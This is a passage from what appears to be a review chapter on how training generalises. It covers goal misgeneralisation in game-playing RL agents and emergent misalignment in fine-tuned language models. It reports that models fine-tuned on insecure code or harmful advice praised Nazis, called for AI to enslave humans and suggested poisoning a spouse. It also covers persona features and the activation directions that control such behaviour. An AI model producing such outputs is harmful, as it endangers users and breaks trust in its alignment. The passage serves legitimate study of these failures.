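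In the original CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" require the same actions, so the reward cannot distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training cannot distinguish two goals, it may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

The agent collected many of the moved coins, mostly because they lay in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A crude policy that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.50 per cent. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it completely would, so the coin may have had a slight effect.

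The agent's behaviour fits "go right", but it could also fit "head for the wall at the end of the level", where the coin had always been. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates when the character was just left of the wall. The actor and the critic share most of their layers and had learned from the same rewards, yet they generalised differently, and neither did so as the designers had intended.

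### How many levels have to separate the goals

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was also enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Such small changes do not always suffice. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In a game from Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present.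 In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters. Only apples had earned them a reward, so the training data contained enough information to separate the two goals, but using it would have improved the agents' scores very little.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the true goal from a proxy such as "go to the corner". A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly is optimal in all the other levels and loses at most 1 in each separating level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Training that stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can therefore end at this policy whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. The theorem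 shows that this outcome is possible, but its likelihood depends on the inductive bias.

Their remedy is to choose the training levels by regret, the shortfall from the best return available in a level $\ell$:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell).$$

Here $V(\pi;\ell)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. Minimax-regret training tries to minimise the policy's regret on the worst levels an adversary can find. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks those levels and training on them corrects the agent. A policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level also has average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, so changing the mixture cannot make it misgeneralise badly.

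Practical methods only approximate this ideal. They store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared them with ordinary training in three small grid games. Agents given ordinary training misgeneralised until separating levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in two games and 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralisation when the share was 1 per cent. The strongest version did so at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level.

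Without such a program, the methods have to estimate the best return, for example by using the highest return so far in that level. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. The separating levels had many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by chance, and the estimated regret was too low. One of the regret-based methods did worse there than ordinary training. These methods also need levels that separate the goals and have correct rewards. Where the methods work, they shift the training distribution towards inputs where the current policy does badly.

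### Colour, shape and the random seed

When two goals differ in appearance instead of position, an agent's choice between them depends on how its network recognises objects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggested that colour mattered more than shape.

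Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained over 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when choosing between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their training levels.

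This happens because computers store colour in separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow pixel is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that relies on the green channel can still see a green line, but one that relies on the red channel can barely tell a green line from a black one. Nothing in the training levels favours either channel. How strongly agents preferred red lines to green ones accounted for about half of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. Some agents behaved much more strangely. Of 512 that had learned to reach a white line, only one competently and consistently chose a white gem over a yellow line.

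### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes, each containing an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object ended the episode with a reward of 1, and each move before that gave a reward of −0.1.

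Each training object was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. A blue second stage would have mirrored a red one, since red and blue each use a single channel. For the later modelling, they added agents trained with a second object in the maze, a distractor that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

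The test mazes contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added one colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

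$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. The formula is restrictive because the odds must multiply. An agent that chooses $A$ three times as often as $B$, and $B$ twice as often as $C$, must choose $A$ six times as often as $C$. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, averaged over the agents.

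They then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses of other colours more than for red objects of other shapes. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. The yellow gem experiment need not conflict with these results, since shape outweighed colour only on average, across these particular shapes and colours in one kind of network.

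Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage contained neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses mostly came to favour red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature.

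### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for every colour and shape in the tests. The object's own colour and shape get a 1 and the rest get a 0. Its value is

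$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where $w$ contains the ten numbers that training changes. The matrix $S$ stays fixed. It determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability $\Pi=e^v/(1+e^v)$.

Simulated training moves $w$ uphill on

$$J=\Pi+\tau h(\Pi),\qquad h(\Pi)=-\Pi\ln\Pi-(1-\Pi)\ln(1-\Pi).$$

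The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when the outcome is a coin toss, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of $J$ with respect to $v$ is $(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)$, which is positive until $v$ reaches $1/\tau$ and zero at that point. Training therefore stops when the goal's value is $1/\tau$, and the numbers have changed from $w_0$ to

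$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

Of all the settings that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$, this is the one closest to $w_0$. The reward fixes only the goal's total value, because the agent never sees the colour without the shape. How the two features share that value depends on $S$, which acts as the inductive bias in this model. Starting from $w_0=0$, training on goal $\phi$ gives any other object $\phi'$ the value

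$$\frac1\tau\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^T\phi}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}.$$

Suppose that the agent learns shape three times as fast as colour, that no feature affects another, and that training stops when the features' values total 4. After training on red crosses, the cross shape has a value of 3 and red has a value of 1. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the blue cross therefore has a value of 3 and the red ring a value of 1. If the agent reaches one of them, the probability that it reaches the blue cross is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$.

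The same numbers reproduce the effects of a second stage of training. Suppose the agent trains first on red rings and then on red crosses. After the first stage, the ring shape holds 3 and red holds 1. A red cross therefore starts with a value of 1 and needs only 3 more, of which the cross shape gets 2.25 and red gets 0.75. Rings now hold 3, crosses 2.25 and red 1.75. The shared colour has grown stronger, and crosses have gained less than the 3 they would have gained without the first stage. The agent would choose a red ring over a red cross about 68 per cent of the time, although it trained on crosses last, because no ring appeared in the second stage and so nothing lowered the ring's value. Reversing the order swaps the values of rings and crosses. If the first goal had been a blue ring, the two goals would have shared no features, and the order would not have mattered.

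Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young took part of their inspiration from a 1972 theory of conditioning that predicts blocking.

### Predicting other kinds of training

The model has 57 parameters: the 55 free entries of $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$. Brown and Young fitted one set of parameters to the observed choices of all the agents. The resulting feature strengths, read from the diagonal of $SS^T$, were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The low figure for diamonds agrees with the behaviour of the agent trained on red diamonds.

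With all the fitted values, the formulas predict that an agent trained on red crosses will choose the blue cross over the red ring with a probability of about 0.87. That is close to the illustration, but the fitted model also predicts that the agent will reach neither object in about a third of episodes.

Brown and Young also ran a harder test, using the model to predict the choices of agents trained differently from those it was fitted to. They first fitted it to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents, then fitted it to agents trained without distractors and tested it on agents trained with them. The table shows the average error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

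| Prediction method | From one stage to two | From no distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model roughly halves the error of a blind guess in the first test and does slightly better in the second. Using only the last stage is clearly worse, so the earlier history matters. Ignoring the order increases the error only a little, even though order had visible effects in the experiments. This may be partly because half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with no feature in common, and for these the order should hardly matter.

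When fitted to all the data, the model picked the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of the pairs that were not near-ties. The figure was only 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young disregarded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Even the best possible model that adds up separate values for colour and shape has an error of 0.125 on the full data, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients.

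So making these predictions required the matrix $S$ as well as the training history and the network's design. Brown and Young obtained $S$ by watching how similar agents behaved, much as Kamb and Ganguli had to measure their patch sizes in a trained network. Brown and Young tested one architecture in one kind of maze, and they trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this, but the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that repeating the same history with another seed could sometimes produce an agent with different preferences.

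### What "preference" means here

The scores summarise which objects an agent reaches and how often. A network whose movements depend more on crosses than on red pixels would produce consistent scores whether or not it represented any outcome it was trying to bring about. The 89.73 per cent accuracy is evidence that a short description fits the behaviour.

The usual definitions of goal misgeneralisation also concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with an agent if its behaviour can be viewed as achieving that goal, and they state that this requires no internal representation of the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules for reacting to what it observes. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward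 and

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where each side averages over many possible rewards or rules. They tried this on artificial paths in a grid. Paths that always led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test depends on which rewards and rules one includes, and it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

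Behaviour alone may also not show whether an agent has the wrong goal or has mistaken one object for another. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft and chops down trees for wood. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, VPT punched the villager to death. Jucys and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralisation, but they also found that the agent had mistaken the villager for a tree trunk, which would mean it was still trying to get wood.

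Settling such questions, or finding evidence of planning, requires looking inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes, and identified channels in its network that track the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' values with those from another maze could steer the agent towards the cheese's location in that maze, though this worked less well for locations far from the agent's usual route to the top right corner.

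## Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes in language models

A language model can take any text as input, whereas a game-playing agent receives only images of its game. When developers fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind, almost every input it later receives differs from those examples.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting the network to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It can continue a chemistry lecture or a villain's speech because its training data contain both. Developers then train it on conversations so that it answers as a helpful assistant and refuses harmful requests.

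Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If $x$ is a user's request and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the desired reply, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The sum covers only the reply, so the model does not learn to write the requests. To save computing power, many researchers keep each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train only a small correction $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. The new weight matrix is $W=W_0+AB$. This method is called LoRA. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and a correction of rank 32, it trains about 330,000 numbers instead of 26 million.

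Fine-tuning a language model on programming examples determines its outputs for similar programming requests. The examples don't specify how the model should answer questions about marriage or history, and one would expect those answers to stay the same.

### Insecure code

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that this expectation can fail badly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. Some answers praised the Nazis or called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

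The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never did. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

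Three comparisons narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The insecure-code model also behaved differently from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It still refused most such requests, including one for a napalm recipe, but answered innocent questions maliciously. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. This model showed essentially no misalignment on the standard questions, although it had learned to write the same code. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have written this code in response to the new requests but not the original ones.

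In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated that control with the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuning it on the educational dataset, and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added to the prompts a sentence about preparing class materials and a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same additions, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3 per cent. The benign reason therefore seems to have confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to prompts resembling the training data, rather than removing it.

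The form of the prompt also mattered for the original dataset. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported more misaligned answers when the researchers put the same questions into a coding template. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, showed the effect too. In one test, Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 58 per cent when the training format attributed the insecure code to an "assistant", and 6 per cent when it attributed the code to a second user.

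The size of the effect varies greatly. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that fine-tuning on 500 unique examples instead of 6,000 produced little misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models and a strong correlation with model size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible one. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, including Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. LoRA left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its near-zero result.

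### Old bird names and economics answers

Harmless examples can have equally broad effects. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the reply gives a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

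Their explanation compares three ways the model could behave. It could remain a modern assistant ($M$), become a nineteenth-century speaker ($N$), or be a nineteenth-century speaker only when someone asks about birds ($B$). If $D$ is the training data, then

$$P(D\mid N)\approx P(D\mid B)\gg P(D\mid M).$$

If a modern assistant is a hundred times less likely than $N$ to give each old name, the 208 examples favour $N$ over $M$ by a factor of $10^{416}$. They do not favour $N$ over $B$, so that choice must come from an inductive bias. Betley and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from pretraining. The pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none who are modern on every subject except birds, so $N$ is the simpler change to the existing network. They present this as an explanation after the fact and offer no general theory for predicting how a new dataset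 will change a model.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether a political slant spreads in the same way. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, without naming parties or politicians. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the right-leaning answers moved right on most other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts were −0.186 and +0.168. Non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, produced almost no shift. The shifts were smaller in the open model Gemma-3, at −0.04 and +0.09.

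The fine-tuning also affected choices between literal directions, such as left and right, clockwise and anticlockwise, or port and starboard. The original model picked the right-hand option 47 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 42 per cent after left-leaning economics. Political views are unlikely to explain a choice such as which way to stir coffee. Graham and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shallow association between words. If so, at least part of what spreads is not a coherent political outlook.

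### A learned persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining. They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from text like that used in GPT-4o's pretraining. They picked the 1,000 features that became most active after harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned.

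The most effective of these features is active in pretraining text where morally questionable characters speak, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The first result is weak evidence on its own, since adding a feature for villains' speech would probably make any model sound like a villain. The other two tie the feature more closely to what fine-tuning changed.

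Further experiments suggest that the models could already behave harmfully before fine-tuning, and that this behaviour was easy to bring out. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused emergent misalignment, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to a "bad boy persona". The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misalignment, and training it on correct health advice, from a different field, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent.

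In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection to find out where such features come from. Using the features that controlled misalignment in four open models, they found stories about villains and domination. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI were still susceptible to emergent misalignment.

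*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that fine-tuning breaks the assistant's safety training and exposes the underlying model's default behaviour, without adding malice. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against this. They used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had little restraint to lose. It misbehaved only in a few narrow areas before being fine-tuned on incorrect advice, but then became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary model did.

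### A shared direction in activation space

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, describe a simpler internal change that needs no dictionary of features. They average a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and take the difference $v$. To remove this direction from an activation vector $a$, they compute

$$a'=a-\frac{a\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

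In a model with 14 billion parameters, $v$ consists of 5,120 numbers. Adding it produced misaligned answers, and removing it from misaligned models made them aligned again. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and advice on extreme sports appeared to learn much the same direction. The cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

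Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that directions do not always transfer. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent. Whether there is a shared direction therefore seems to depend on the datasets and models compared, and a developer could not rely on a direction from one dataset to repair a model trained on another.

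### Why training does not stay narrow

A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well would also fit the medical examples. Soligo and colleagues trained such a model, but they had to add a penalty for every change in its answers outside medicine, because mixing in good advice on other subjects was not enough.

They then compared the narrow model with a generally misaligned one. The general solution achieved a lower loss on the medical examples for the same size of change to the weights, and its loss rose less when they slightly disturbed the learned change. These results suggest why standard training would favour the general solution, in line with the bird-name explanation. Soligo and colleagues stress that they have not tested whether these measures can predict how a model will generalise.

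Evans adds that each example in the insecure-code data makes a malicious assistant slightly more probable, and no example shows the assistant behaving well on another subject to counter this. The change can therefore spread to other subjects even though the training task does not require it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying the schedule for the size of the training steps to look for a better solution without a special penalty. When one run fitted the data at least as well as another, it scored at most about 5 points out of 100 higher on alignment or harmlessness, measured on large sets of test questions. Lower loss generally went with more misalignment. However, they varied only the schedule, and Soligo and colleagues had already shown that a narrow solution exists.

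*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Evans had described insecure code and misaligned answers as increasing gradually and together. Both can be true if training keeps lowering the loss after the model is already good at the task.

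### Distance from the training data

A persona or a direction describes what changed inside a model after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried to predict, from the model as it was before, which prompts the change would affect. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the requests in the fine-tuning data and record its activations in a middle layer at the last token of each request. Their average is the centroid $\mu$.
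2. Run the same model on a test prompt $x$, record the activation $a(x)$ in the same way, and compute the distance

$$d(x)=1-\frac{a(x)\cdot\mu}{\|a(x)\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

3. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts, and have another model score how evil each answer is, from 0 to 100.
4. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and compare each group's distance with its average score.

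The 822 test prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts, asked a small model to answer them in an evil way, and kept those that it gave a clearly evil answer to. This removed prompts where almost no answer could be harmful. They used twelve combinations of model and training dataset. The datasets contained insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice.

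Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers in all twelve cases. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean the scores fell with every step away from the data. Before harmful fine-tuning, the average correlation for the same models was about −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not just the ones that always drew worse answers.

The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of prompts, and it could be much weaker for single prompts. If distance explained only 5 per cent of the variance between individual scores, the correlation for single prompts would be about −0.22. Averaging over 20 prompts would shrink the unrelated variance by a factor of 20, and the correlation between groups would strengthen to about −0.72. Li and colleagues also report each model's result from the layer where it was strongest, although the correlation was negative across many layers. The nearby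 prompts also tended to be more open-ended for the three advice datasets, which could explain part of the effect, but Li and colleagues found no such tendency for insecure code.

The format of the training data can change how much misalignment fine-tuning causes, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming tasks, so that a harmful recommendation became the output of a function, and rewrote insecure code as requests for advice. Changing only the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. They conclude that examples in an advice format have a stronger effect because they resemble the test questions more closely. Medical and programming datasets usually differ in format as well as subject, so it is risky to conclude from comparing them that one subject causes more misalignment than the other.

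### How similarity could spread a change

Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on up to 1,414 test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. The activations explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variance in those scores. But fitting the predictor required scores from models that were already fine-tuned, so a developer could not use it to predict the effects of a new dataset before training.

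They also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations. The activations for training and test prompts moved in similar directions, especially when the prompts had overlapped more before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3 per cent for an overlap calculated from random directions. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer and when they averaged the activations over all prompt tokens.

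The formula for training by gradient descent in the first section gives one reason to expect this pattern. There, $K(x,x_n)$ measures how much learning from example $x_n$ changes the output for a new input $x$. In the simplest case, a layer that multiplies an incoming vector $a$ by its weights contributes

$$\big(a(x)\cdot a(x_n)\big)\big(b(x)\cdot b(x_n)\big),$$

where $b$ measures how the output responds to changes in the layer's result. The first factor is large when the two inputs produce similar activations, which is roughly what Li and colleagues' distance measures. The direction of the change also depends on the second factor and on the error that training corrects, and the distance includes neither.

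### How much can be known in advance

The secure-code and insecure-code datasets contain the same requests. The distance depends only on the requests, so each test prompt is equally far from both datasets, although only one of them causes misalignment. The distance would also be identical for the right-leaning and left-leaning economics answers, which respond to the same 200 questions. A developer can use the method to decide where to look for a change, but not to predict whether the change will be harmful or what it will be. Similarity scores for proteins have the same limit, since they indicate which predictions to doubt but don't give the correct pose.

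The ranking also fails for small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to a question, scores for versions of the same question could differ by more than 50 points, and distance explained almost none of this variation. They then fitted a direction in activation space to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts. This worked better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases, but it requires fine-tuning the model first.

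Even a perfect forecast of a model's overall misalignment rate would leave much of its behaviour unpredicted. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one of eight behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, differed by more than 0.20 on the study's scale. The overall rate left 40.5 per cent of the variance in the models' scores on these behaviours unexplained.

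Graham and colleagues tested a way to preview such changes without fine-tuning. They put five of the economics examples into the original model's prompt and asked it about other topics. Where the examples shifted its answers, fine-tuning usually shifted them further in the same direction, but fine-tuning also changed answers on topics where the examples had no effect. One fine-tuned model gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, while the prompted model gave none. The preview would also have missed the best-known case, the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, because the model showed no such misalignment with insecure-code examples in its prompt.

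Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against the persona account. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models either instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, all three should show the same pattern. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and evil answers on the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

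| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The average for the instructed models is close to zero, but the results vary widely. In Olmo, an instruction to be evil produced as strong a link with distance as fine-tuning did. The comparison also assumes that a persona is equally strong on every prompt. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that depend on cues in the prompt. A villainous persona that is stronger on prompts closer to the training data would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found.

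A defender of the persona account can also point out that distance doesn't explain why training on old bird names should lead a model to mention the telegraph. Pretraining text connects the two because the same writers used both, and "persona" can name such a group of connected behaviours without any single character behind it. The account also explains why a benign reason for the same insecure code made such a difference, since the reason changes what kind of speaker would have written it. It also helps explain the details of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction.

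So far, researchers have mostly identified the persona after seeing the results. Someone who saw only the bird names could have guessed either a Victorian naturalist or a modern historian of ornithology. Graham and colleagues came closer to predicting the result in advance. They trained some models to prefer country music, which they associated with conservative Americans, and others to prefer pop and hip-hop, which they associated with progressive Americans. The models' political answers shifted accordingly. The prediction was less accurate for a model trained to answer like a snobbish professor of classical music, which moved to the right overall, as expected, but to the left on the environment.

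## Training on principles and on documents about the model

Fine-tuning on insecure code or old bird names changed language models' behaviour far beyond the examples. Developers would like to use this effect deliberately, so that good conduct in a few thousand training conversations carries over to situations unlike any of them. They usually write a description of how the model should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. But many policies fit this limited set of conversations equally well.

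### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* how a developer can influence which policy a model learns. They fine-tuned two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on identical chat transcripts in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value cheap and widely available things, because they like American culture, or simply because they like those cheeses.

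The copies differed in their earlier training. In midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained each copy on a different set of synthetic documents, written by another language model. One set attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly.

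The argument about bird names applies here too. Let $A$ be an assistant that values affordability, $U$ one that values American culture, and $D$ the cheese transcripts. Bayes' rule gives

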